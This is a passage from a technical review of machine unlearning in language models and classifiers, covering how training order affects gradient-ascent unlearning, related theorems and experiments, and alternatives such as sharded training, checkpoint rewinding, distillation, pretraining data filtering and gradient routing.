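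Both models then go through gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ on the same $k$ forget examples, which have inputs $X_U$ and answers $y_U$. Each step adds $\frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top e$ to a model's weights $\theta$, where $e = X_U\theta - y_U$ is the vector of the model's current errors on these examples.

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels $y_U$. The gap between their weights, $\Delta_t$, therefore follows

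$$\Delta_{t} = (I + M)\,\Delta_{t-1}, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U.$$

Now split the initial gap into a part inside the span of the forget inputs, meaning the directions that weighted sums of those inputs can form, and a part at right angles to it. If $P$ is the projection onto the span,

$$\Delta_t = (I+M)^t P\Delta_0 + (I-P)\Delta_0.$$

Gradient ascent amplifies the gap inside the span at every step and never changes the gap outside it. After enough steps for the growing part to dominate, the distance between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs, measured as in the definition of retrain equivalence, satisfies

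$$d\big(\theta_{AB}^{(t)}, \theta_{BA}^{(t)}\big) \ge \frac{\sigma^2\, \|P\Delta_0\|_2^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to changes inside the span, and $\rho$ is an average growth rate per step. At $\rho = 0.1$, the factor $(1+\rho)^{2t}$ reaches about 45 after 20 steps and about 14,000 after 50.

If both models were within $\varepsilon$ of the retrained model, they could be at most $4\varepsilon$ apart. If the gap is larger, at least one has failed. Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: using only forget-set gradients, working without knowledge of the training history, and achieving retrain equivalence.

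### Where later training moves an early effect

An invented example with two weights illustrates the part outside the span. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The forget example has input $(1,0)$ and answer 1, and the retained example has input $(1,1)$ and answer 0. Training uses the loss above with $\mu = 0.01$. A model retrained from zero weights on only the retained example already predicts the right answer, so its weights stay at $(0,0)$.

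Suppose the step size makes the error on the forget example grow by 10% per step, and ascent stops when the prediction for that example reaches 0, the retrained model's prediction.

| Training order | Weights before unlearning | Steps needed | Weights afterwards | Prediction for the retained example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget example first | (0.498, −0.493) | about 7 | (0, −0.493) | −0.493 |
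| Forget example last | (0.990, 0) | about 48 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The model that learned the forget example last fits it almost perfectly, so the gradient starts near zero and unlearning is slow. But the example's whole effect is in $w_1$, which gradient ascent can change, and the model ends up identical to the retrained one.

When the forget example comes first, later training cancels its effect on the retained example by lowering both weights equally. This moves about half of the early effect into $w_2$. Unlearning is then fast, but it cannot change $w_2$ because the forget example's second input is zero. The unlearned model therefore matches the retrained one on the forget example but is wrong about the retained example.

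Training again on the retained example brings the weights to about $(0.25, -0.25)$, half as far from the retrained model as they were before unlearning. Each further round of ascent and repair halves the distance again. But in the earlier two-path example, repair preserved the imbalance between the paths. Whether retained data helps therefore depends on whether it contains any information about the part that needs correcting.

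### Limits of the theorem

Gradient ascent on a squared loss is unstable regardless of the order of the training data. Each model's error on the forget set also grows exponentially, so both models may be useless by the time the bound is large. The proof uses training order only to show that the two models start with different weights, and a difference in starting weights from any other cause would grow in the same way.

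The theorem also compares the models after the same number of steps. In the example above, stopping each model when it reaches the right prediction removes the gap inside the span but not the gap outside it. One model needs seven times as many steps as the other.

Whether both models should match the same target depends on the forget set. If the forget set is exactly one training stage, retraining without it gives the same model for both orders. If it is spread across both stages, retraining without it in each order generally gives two different models, and the theorem does not rule out each unlearned model matching the one retrained in its own order.

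A linear model learns no features, so gradients from the forget examples can change its weights only in fixed directions. In a neural network, those directions shift as the weights change, so gradient ascent might reach structure that it could not change at first, or damage structure that it should have left alone.

The theorem applies only to gradient ascent, but *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves limits for every method that receives only the trained model and the forget set. For example, a learner that stores only the smallest positive example it has seen will store 3 whether its positive examples are 3, 4 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. Retraining without the 3 gives 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. An unlearning method receives the same information in both cases, the stored 3 and the request to forget it, so it cannot match retraining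 in both.

Training can discard information that deletion would need. For a standard linear classifier that maximizes the margin between two classes, Radić and colleagues show that no unlearning method working without that information can guarantee any fixed level of closeness to retraining for all datasets while remaining useful. Their argument does not depend on training order.

These worst cases don't apply to a model that memorizes its whole training set. To support deleting up to $m$ examples, a learner like the one above must store on the order of $m$ times as much information as ordinary training keeps. Large language models memorize a good deal of their data, so they may retain some of the information unlearning needs, but a method that follows forget-set gradients may not be able to use it.

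Neither result makes the retrained model a meaningless target. They show that some methods lack the information to reach it.

### The forget set in four positions

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages. One stage taught the model to follow instructions, using 4,000 examples. Another used TOFU's 4,000 questions about invented authors, and a third used 8,000 worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The remaining stage used the forget set, 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests that all began with the same apology. The researchers placed the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other stages in the same order.

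Each of the resulting 20 models then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. The table gives the fall in average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rephrasings of it after one pass of gradient ascent:

| Position of refusals | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
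| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

(Unlearning used half the learning rate for the 13- and 14-billion-parameter models, so the columns are not directly comparable.)

Position made a large difference within every model and also affected other abilities. In Qwen2.5 14B, gradient ascent raised GSM8K accuracy by 5.9 points when the refusals came first and lowered it by 22.5 points when they came third. In Llama 2 13B, accuracy rose in every case, by 12.1 to 36.2 points, possibly because refusal training had made that model refuse some mathematics problems. These changes depend on each model's accuracy before unlearning, so they do not show how far apart the finished models were.

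Before unlearning, two versions of Llama 3.2 1B trained on data in different orders gave nearly identical predictions on both the refusals and the retained questions, but they then diverged. The same happened with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In both cases, the training order had left internal differences that did not show up in the earlier predictions.

The pattern persisted when Yu and colleagues changed the learning rate and its schedule. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds, but only for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Results from different seeds were close for the first few steps and then spread out, so small differences grow during unlearning, whatever their source. *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* reports that, in image classifiers, presenting the same forget examples in a different order during gradient ascent also changes how much the model forgets and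 retains.

Yu and colleagues did not compare the unlearned models with a retrained one. This would have taken fairly little compute, because leaving out the refusals gives the same three stages in the same order wherever the refusals were placed, so one extra model could have served as the target for all four positions. Without it, nobody can tell which position came closest, or whether the differences exceed a reasonable tolerance $\varepsilon$.

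The experiments also cover only local methods and short fine-tuning stages. The oldest forget set was only three fine-tuning stages old. Yu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so training on the forget set could not alter the pretrained weights. Structure that forms in the first days of pretraining may behave differently.

### How far the forgetting spreads

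Training order also affected whether unlearning one answer suppressed other answers with the same meaning. In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, Yu and colleagues used 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two compliant answers worded differently. They trained the model on the three types of response in all six possible orders, then applied gradient ascent to one of the two compliant answers.

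In four of the six training orders, only the targeted wording became unlikely. In the other two, where the model had learned the targeted wording first, both compliant answers became less likely than the refusal. Later training on the other responses may have linked the two compliant answers, so that making one less likely also made the other less likely.

This evidence is thin because it comes from one model and 40 prompts, but it suggests that unlearning older data can have wider effects. That could help a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability. It could remove too much for a developer trying to match a retrained model, because a model that had trained on the second wording would still be able to produce it.

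### Why the newest data might be slowest to unlearn

The refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had just learned them, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. Their detailed scores show it in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The two exceptions are SimNPO in both Qwen models, though they mention only one exception in the text. At other learning rates, the effect persisted in Qwen2.5 1.5B but appeared in the Llama model only when the rate was high.

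A likely reason is that the model fits its newest data best. Both learning-rate schedules in the study lower the rate at the end of each stage, which lets the model settle close to the best fit for that stage's data. Later stages then pull it away. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary forgetting in image classifiers. The model ends near the optimum for the data it saw last, so the difference between the two orders comes mostly from later training worsening its fit to earlier data.

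Gradient ascent starts with a small gradient when the model fits the data well. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient with respect to its output score has size $1-p$, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. This delays the second model in the two-weight example. But the language models were trained with AdamW, which rescales small gradients, so weak gradients alone may not explain their delay. A run with a constant learning rate would help show how much the learning rate schedule contributes.

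Models that had learned the refusals last often kept more of their other abilities too. Since Yu and colleagues compared models after the same amount of unlearning, this may only mean that those models had changed less. A fairer comparison would train the models until all had forgotten the same amount, then measure how much of their other abilities they had lost.

Only the last training stage stood out. Among the other three, gradient ascent unlearned refusals from the first stage fastest in two models, from the second in one, and from the third in two. The study found no sign that data becomes steadily easier or harder to unlearn with age.

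### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

Other findings seem to contradict the recency effect. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied two language models that also take images as input. It compared their knowledge of real people and landmarks from pretraining with their knowledge of invented ones added by fine-tuning. With the same NPO settings, accuracy on the invented material collapsed within the first epoch, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly.

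The pretrained knowledge was older, but it also differed in other ways. A famous landmark appears in many photographs and texts, and a model may use what it knows about the landmark to answer questions about a city or its history. The model learned about the invented landmarks only during a short period of fine-tuning, and that knowledge had few such connections. Yu and colleagues varied the order of stages within fine-tuning, so the two studies test different things.

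Chew and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the difference. Fine-tuned knowledge can in principle be removed at no cost to what the model knew before, by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, they prove that lowering the model's score on the target by $\gamma$ lowers its score on other knowledge by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

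where $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants and their assumptions make the result positive. A bound of this form arises if the weights must move at least a distance $\gamma/K$, and if moving a distance $r$ in any direction costs at least $\mu r^2/2 - \varepsilon_0 r$.

That is a strong condition, because the small network that Belrose and Scherlis studied had thousands of directions in which the weights could move with almost no effect on ordinary predictions. The comparison also gives fine-tuned knowledge an advantage that has little to do with its age. Going back to earlier weights requires a saved copy, which a local method does not have. With a suitable copy, a developer could also return to the weights from before the last pretraining data, but the model would lose anything it learned afterwards.

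### Age and learning speed

Researchers also report that the first examples a network learns are the last it forgets. In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) trained image classifiers on 50 classes for 100 epochs and then on 50 others. They measured how quickly a network learned an example by the fraction of the first 100 epochs in which it classified the example correctly. Networks were much more likely to remember faster-learned examples after training on the new classes, with a correlation of 0.995. This correlation was calculated from averages over groups of examples, so it would be lower for individual examples.

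Because every image in the first task was available from the first epoch, the examples that counted as learned early were those that were easier for the network to learn. The result therefore concerns how quickly examples were learned, not how early in training they were introduced.

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget question-answering tasks by fine-tuning it on random answers. The examples it learned first were typically the last it forgot, but the correlation was modest. They measured the learning order by fine-tuning the model again after it had forgotten the task, so this order doesn't show when the model first encountered similar material in pretraining.

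Pan and colleagues found weak correlations between how quickly a model learns an individual example and how hard that example is to remove deliberately, so even learning speed seems to be an unreliable guide to removal difficulty. Their measure of difficulty comes from the classical influence function, so it cannot detect effects of training order.

### Frequency and wording

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) use a controlled experiment to separate how often a model sees a text from how early it sees it. They trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as the others. They drew texts at random throughout training, so the frequent biographies did not appear systematically earlier or later than the rest.

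They then unlearned facts such as a person's employer by training against questions about them. In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies. When the model had to complete a biography instead, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy on the frequent ones. Larger models more often answered the questions wrongly while still completing the biographies correctly. Training models to answer "I don't know" left biography accuracy above 98% in both groups, so that method only changed how the models responded to questions.

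Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. They grouped facts by how often the relevant names appeared together in that data, with at least a hundredfold difference between the frequent and rare groups. When they applied unlearning to the capitals of countries, the model lost the rare facts faster and more completely. Frequency could therefore account for much of the difference between real and invented landmarks, even if age has no effect of its own.

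How training texts combine facts also affects unlearning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the same invented facts written in different ways. Removing a single fact was harder when it shared a passage with facts the model was supposed to keep, and unlearning was easier when the whole passage belonged to the forget set. All the facts came from the same stage of training, so how early the model learned them could not explain the difference.

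Wu and colleagues found that training on several paraphrases of each fact made unlearning more effective, even though the model then saw each fact more often. This does not necessarily conflict with the biography experiment, in which Krishnan and colleagues repeated only one group. Wu and colleagues paraphrased both the forgotten and the retained facts, so the forgotten facts were no more frequent than the rest.

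### Memorization

Evidence also seems to conflict on whether memorization makes unlearning harder. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, highly memorized examples were harder to unlearn. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that such examples tend to be atypical and learned late in training, which would make late-learned examples harder to remove. But Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, conclude that stronger memorization makes forgetting easier.

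The disagreement is partly about what counts as easy. Chang and Khanna analyze simultaneous descent on retained data and ascent on forget data, close to a minimum of the loss. Suppose both losses curve along the same direction, with curvature $h_r$ for the retained data and $h_f$ for the forget data. If $\alpha$ is the weight on forgetting, each step multiplies a small displacement in this direction by an average of

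$$1 - \eta(1-\alpha)h_r + \eta\alpha h_f.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $h_r = 2$ and $h_f = 1$, the factor is 0.95, so the retained data pulls the weights back and unlearning fails. If the model has memorized a quirk that no retained example shares, $h_r$ is near zero and the factor is about 1.05, so the weights move away.

In this analysis, forgetting counts as successful when the weights leave the old minimum. That falls far short of matching a retrained model, and it can also happen when a model collapses. Zhao and colleagues asked how close unlearning came to retraining. By that standard, a memorized example is harder to unlearn because it has more influence to remove, even though removing it may disturb less of the model.

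*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) lists causes of unlearning difficulty from earlier studies of image classifiers, including memorization, distance from the boundary between classes, and how entangled the forget and retain sets are. The list does not include how early in training the model saw the data.

### A direct test of shared structure

Entanglement is the factor closest to scaffolding influence, because when the same structure supports both abilities to be forgotten and abilities to be retained, it is hard to change one set without affecting the other. Most earlier experiments varied the data or the unlearning method and kept the model the same, but Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

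One experiment used six language models, each with 254 million parameters, trained on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Five of the models used gradient masking, a training method that steers what a model learns from chosen data into chosen parameters, for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The sixth trained normally. More masking kept biology further apart from other subjects in the models' final-layer activations, according to three measures.

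Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods, all of which use retained data. They compared the damage to other subjects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With a weighted form of gradient ascent, the models that best separated biology suffered about a quarter as much damage as the normally trained model. The reduction was also about fourfold with RMU, though RMU did little damage to any model. With a method that pushes the weights away from their original values, the normally trained model suffered only 1.3 times as much damage, and the results for different models overlapped.

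This is the best evidence so far that shared structure causes collateral damage, since the data and unlearning methods stayed the same. But besides changing how much two subjects share, masking concentrates biology in a small part of the network, which might help an unlearning method even if the amount of sharing stayed the same. The experiment also measured only loss on biology and other text. It did not compare predictions with those of a retrained model, so it did not test whether unlearning removed the structure that biology text had helped to build.

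Shared structure can make a fact more or less likely to survive unlearning, depending on the method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah (2025) found that more entangled facts were easier to recover after one unlearning method (correlations of 0.16 to 0.33) but harder to recover after gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs (−0.14 to −0.25). Gradient ascent may disrupt highly connected facts more thoroughly, but this would also put the connected knowledge at risk.

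Early entanglement between forget and retain examples can decrease later in training. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared networks before and after grokking, a late switch to a method that generalizes. After grokking, the gradients on forget and retain examples overlapped less, and unlearning did less collateral damage.

One of the biology models trained normally for the first 40% of its steps, long enough for biology and other subjects to develop shared structure, and then with masking for the remaining 60%. It still ended up in the well-separated group, but the model that trained normally for 60% of its steps did not. Perhaps the shared structure had become harder to undo by then, or perhaps the remaining 40% was too short for masking to work. Extending the masked phase of that model would distinguish the two explanations.

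## Methods that go beyond gradient updates on the forget set

Retraining from scratch on the retain set removes both the direct and the scaffolding influence of the forget set. Other methods save compute by repeating only part of the training, by copying the model into a new network, or by preparing for deletion in advance.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). SISA divides the training data into $S$ shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information passing between them. It answers queries by combining the models' outputs. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The other models were not trained on the example, so none of its influence remains.

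Slicing saves some more compute. Each shard consists of $R$ slices, and its model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on. The program saves the weights before adding each slice, so a deletion only requires restarting from the weights saved before the affected one. If every stage makes the same number of passes through its data, deleting an example from a random slice costs an average of

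$$\frac{2R+1}{3R}$$

of the shard's training time. Slicing therefore never saves more than a third on average, and it saves nothing for an example in the first slice.

The savings also shrink when several requests arrive together. If $k$ deleted examples fall in random shards, the expected share of models to retrain is $1-(1-1/S)^k$. With 20 shards, the share is 5% for one example, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this as a limitation of SISA.

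Each model in SISA also learns from only a fraction of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks, but on complex ones it needs additional techniques such as transfer learning, where every model starts from an already trained network. SISA's guarantee then no longer covers the data used to train that network, which in a language model is the data that would have built the early structure.

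### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

A developer who saved copies of the weights during training can restore the last copy made before the model saw any of the forget set, then repeat the rest of the run without that data. This also removes both kinds of influence. The earlier the first forget example appeared, the more training the developer has to repeat. If it appeared 1% of the way through, the developer has to repeat 99% of the run.

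If a forget set is scattered through the training data, its first example usually appears early, even when the set is small. When $k$ examples fall at random points in a single pass, the first appears on average $1/(k+1)$ of the way through, which is 1% for 99 examples. Rewinding therefore saves the most compute for data that developers add late, such as fine-tuning data.

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) rewinds training a shorter distance. The original run takes $T$ steps of gradient descent, each on the whole dataset. To delete $m$ of the $n$ examples, the program returns to the weights saved at step $T-K$, trains for $K$ steps on the other examples, and adds random noise to every weight. The noise has to hide what remains of the forget set's effect on the saved weights.

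The guarantee compares the unlearned model $\theta_u$ with a retrained model $\theta_r$ that has received the same noise. For every set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr(\theta_u \in O) \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr(\theta_r \in O) + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, nobody can reliably tell which procedure produced a given model, even by reading its weights. The noise needs a standard deviation of

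$$\sigma = \frac{2mG\,h(K)\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{Ln\epsilon},$$

where $G$ limits the size of the gradients and $L$ limits how quickly they change. If $m$ is much smaller than $n$ and the step size is $\eta$, then $h(K)$ is approximately

$$(1+\eta L)^T - (1+\eta L)^K.$$

With $\eta L = 0.01$ and $T = 1{,}000$, repeating half the steps lowers the required noise by only 0.7%, and halving the noise requires repeating about 930 steps. The proof has to allow for the worst case, in which every later step magnifies an early difference, so it provides little guarantee about early effects until the developer has repeated almost the whole run. At $K = T$, the noise is zero and the method is ordinary retraining.

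Mu and Klabjan tested the method on small classifiers. One classified photographs of 100 celebrities as showing a man or a woman, and the forget set was all the photographs of a few of them. Retraining lowered the classifier's score on those photographs from 0.999 to 0.946, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Repeating 74% of the steps and adding a fixed amount of noise lowered it to 0.900. Mu and Klabjan treat a larger drop as a sign of better unlearning, but this score was below the retrained model's. The score on test photographs was also lower, at 0.953 compared with 0.984, so some of the drop came from the classifier getting worse overall.

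They can also reconstruct an earlier checkpoint that nobody saved, by solving

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t+1} + \eta \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

for the earlier weights $\theta_t$, where $f$ is the loss on the whole training set. This differs from gradient ascent on the forget set, which uses the gradient at the current weights and leaves out the rest of the data. It is one reason why gradient ascent does not retrace the original training. Exact reconstruction assumes small steps of plain gradient descent on the full dataset, and language models train on small batches with Adam.

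Hu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for models that learn tasks one after another. In their simplest method, the developer lets later training weaken the deleted task's effect, then adds enough noise to cover an upper bound on what remains of it. This method needs almost no storage but harms the model most when the deleted task is recent. Old tasks are easier to delete only if later training shrinks their effects.

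### Distillation into a new network

In their output-matching experiment, Lee and colleagues showed that training the original model to match a retrained model's outputs doesn't fully remove what it was meant to forget. Their remedy, unlearn-and-distill, first applies a standard unlearning method to the model, then trains a randomly initialized student to match the resulting model's next-token probabilities on unlabelled training text.

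The students relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a retrained model. The results depended on the quality of the teacher. After unlearning with RMU, the arithmetic teacher got only 62% of addition and subtraction problems right and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. A teacher unlearned by making its answers as uncertain as possible solved 80% of the former and 1.3% of the latter, and its student was more resistant to relearning.

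Training a new student takes about as much compute as retraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random starting weights, $\alpha$ controls the amount of damage, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the student is a new random network. Distillation continues until the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the training data once.

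More damage made the student more resistant to relearning but took more steps to repair. For Korean, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a retrained model with 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas retraining on filtered data needs labels for all of it. UNDO needs so few because the unlearning step uses a small sample of the unwanted material and distillation uses unlabelled text.

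UNDO's student starts out closer to its teacher than the formula might suggest. The main experiments used $\beta = 0.1$. If the teacher's weights are about as large as the random ones, then at $\alpha = 0.6$ the student's starting weights are mostly a shrunken copy of the teacher's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the weights without adding noise can also work.

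In the earlier two-path example, shrinking would fail because, like weight decay, it leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged. Shrinking does much more damage to a real network. The slower relearning shows that UNDO removed something useful for Korean, but not whether it replaced structure that the network had learned from Korean and was using for English.

The results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, using $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise. The resulting model resisted relearning of hazardous knowledge better than the same model without UNDO, but its score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that the student needed more training, since the distillation text amounted to only 0.015% of the original pretraining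 data.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

A fresh student can learn from its teacher only the structure that affects the outputs it copies. In the two-path example, gradient ascent and repair left path 1 contributing 0.981 and path 2 contributing 0.019. If a student with equal starting weights copies this teacher only on the later data, where both inputs are 1, it learns to predict 1 with an equal split between the paths, as a retrained model would. If the distillation data also includes the early input, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the teacher predicts 0.981 for that input, and the student learns the imbalance.

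Shinnick and colleagues trained models on stack data before ordinary text. The stack data barely affected the models' text predictions, so a newly initialized student trained only to copy those predictions would probably miss most of the advantage in reasoning that the stack data later gave. Nobody seems to have tried this.

A student that starts close to its teacher may inherit more. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta + \delta$ and the student's be $\theta$, with $\delta$ small. On any chosen inputs, their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One gradient step on the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \delta$. The dot product of this change with $\delta$ is

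$$\eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0,$$

so copying the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher's weights along the line between them, whatever the inputs are about. English text could therefore pull the student towards weights that also matter for Korean. This is a common explanation for subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seems unrelated to the trait.

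The calculation assumes that $\delta$ is small, so it does not apply to a student with random weights, for which $\delta$ is large. UNDO with a low $\alpha$ comes closer to meeting this assumption, which may be one reason why less damaged students relearn Korean faster. They also keep more of the old weights, which may explain it too.

### Filtering before training

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can leave that data out of the first training run. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained a small classifier to decide whether each token was medical, using labels derived from sparse autoencoder features. Then they trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on web text, filtering the medical tokens either by loss masking, which keeps the tokens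 in the input but does not train the model to predict them, or by removal, which replaces them with a placeholder.

Filtering worked better in larger models. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. When Rathi and Radford filtered whole documents instead, the difference in compute was about 30-fold. The differences in loss are smaller, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, using 7,000 times less compute would raise it by about 56%. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their performance in subjects outside biology and medicine did not noticeably drop.

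Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical text until each predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. The removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the document-filtering model 1.5 times as many. (The paper's summary gives a round figure of ten for filtering in general.) The RMU model recovered faster even though it started with a much higher loss on medical text.

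Loss masking may have done worse because the model still reads the medical tokens. Learning to predict the ordinary words that follow trains it to use the medical words before them, so these words can still affect its internal structure. Removal prevents the content of any token it catches from influencing the model, either directly or as scaffolding.

Filtering is less reliable at removing a capability, because a model may learn a skill from data that seems unrelated to it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some data improves medical ability without containing medical knowledge. They also cite GPT-2, which learned basic French from short quotations in English documents. Text on chemistry or statistics could similarly make medicine easier to learn, and a medical classifier would leave most of that text in the training data.

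Some behaviours may not come from any small set of examples. Researchers tried to remove behaviours that appeared in OLMo 3, an open language model, after it was trained to act as an assistant, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several attribution methods to rank the training examples by how much they contributed to each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and repeated that stage of training. This generally worked no better than removing random examples. Most of the behaviours also appeared when the model was trained only on coding problems.

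Their tentative explanation is that the model had learned an assistant-like way of responding earlier in training, and almost any later assistant data could bring it out. Filtering worked better on refusals, which were the main exception. If the explanation is right, filtering the later data doesn't remove what the model learned earlier. A developer would have to change the earlier data, where it might also be hard to find a distinct set of documents responsible.

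EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* recommends pretraining filters mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argues that suppressing knowledge after pretraining is plausible only when users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. However, filtering can't fix an unfiltered model that has already been released without fully retraining it.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

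Gradient routing lets the model train on the unwanted data but controls which weights that data can change. In Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, the method replaces a layer's activations $h$ during training with

$$\tilde{h} = m \odot h + (1-m) \odot \mathrm{stop}(h).$$

The function $\mathrm{stop}$ passes on the value of $h$ but blocks its gradient, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. When the mask $m$ contains only ones and zeros, $\tilde{h}$ equals $h$, so the mask does not change the model's predictions. Only the parts of the layer where $m$ is 1 receive a gradient through $\tilde{h}$. The developer chooses a different mask for each kind of data and, after training, deletes the region chosen for the data to be forgotten.

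Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added neurons to the model and directed what it learned from words in those stories to the added neurons. After training, they deleted these neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When they labelled only some of the tree stories, this method reduced the model's ability on tree stories more than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data did. The model also got worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data they had directed to the added neurons.

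They explain the success with partial labels by an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples builds a feature in the chosen region. That feature also lowers the loss on related unlabelled examples, which leaves little training signal for the rest of the network to learn its own version. The same mechanism could let an early feature persist in ordinary training, but here the developer decides where the feature forms.

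Absorption also appeared in larger models. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the activations. That dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and Los Angeles. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed 20 words related to virology to a region of the model. Deleting that region raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.94, which was more than it raised the loss on virology text. After some training on ordinary text to repair the damage and a short relearning test on virology, the loss was still higher than before the deletion, by 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the virology score barely changed the result.

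Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), blocks the gradients of weights instead of gradients passing through activations. Wybitul and colleagues used a version of it to vary how much structure biology shared with other subjects. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Labelled biology text could change only the weights of these heads and units. For a random 10% of other text, they switched the biology weights off, which trained the rest of the network to work without them. The remaining 90% trained the whole network normally.

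*Beyond Data Filtering* reports that, on Wikipedia text, this method removed more biology knowledge than filtering for the same loss of other knowledge, and was less affected by labelling errors. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed a version with a separate module for each dangerous subject, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. In one experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Anthropic reports that deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, and that the deleted knowledge was about as hard to relearn as it was after filtering. General performance did not suffer.

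### Whether early shared features can be confined

Absorption is a problem when the forget set teaches something the retain set would also have taught. Suppose the model learns a feature for matching subjects with verbs from early Korean text, and this feature is stored in the reserved weights. When the model trains on English text, it reuses this feature instead of learning a new one, so deleting the reserved weights damages its English. A model retrained without the Korean text would have learned the feature from English, so the deletion removes too much.

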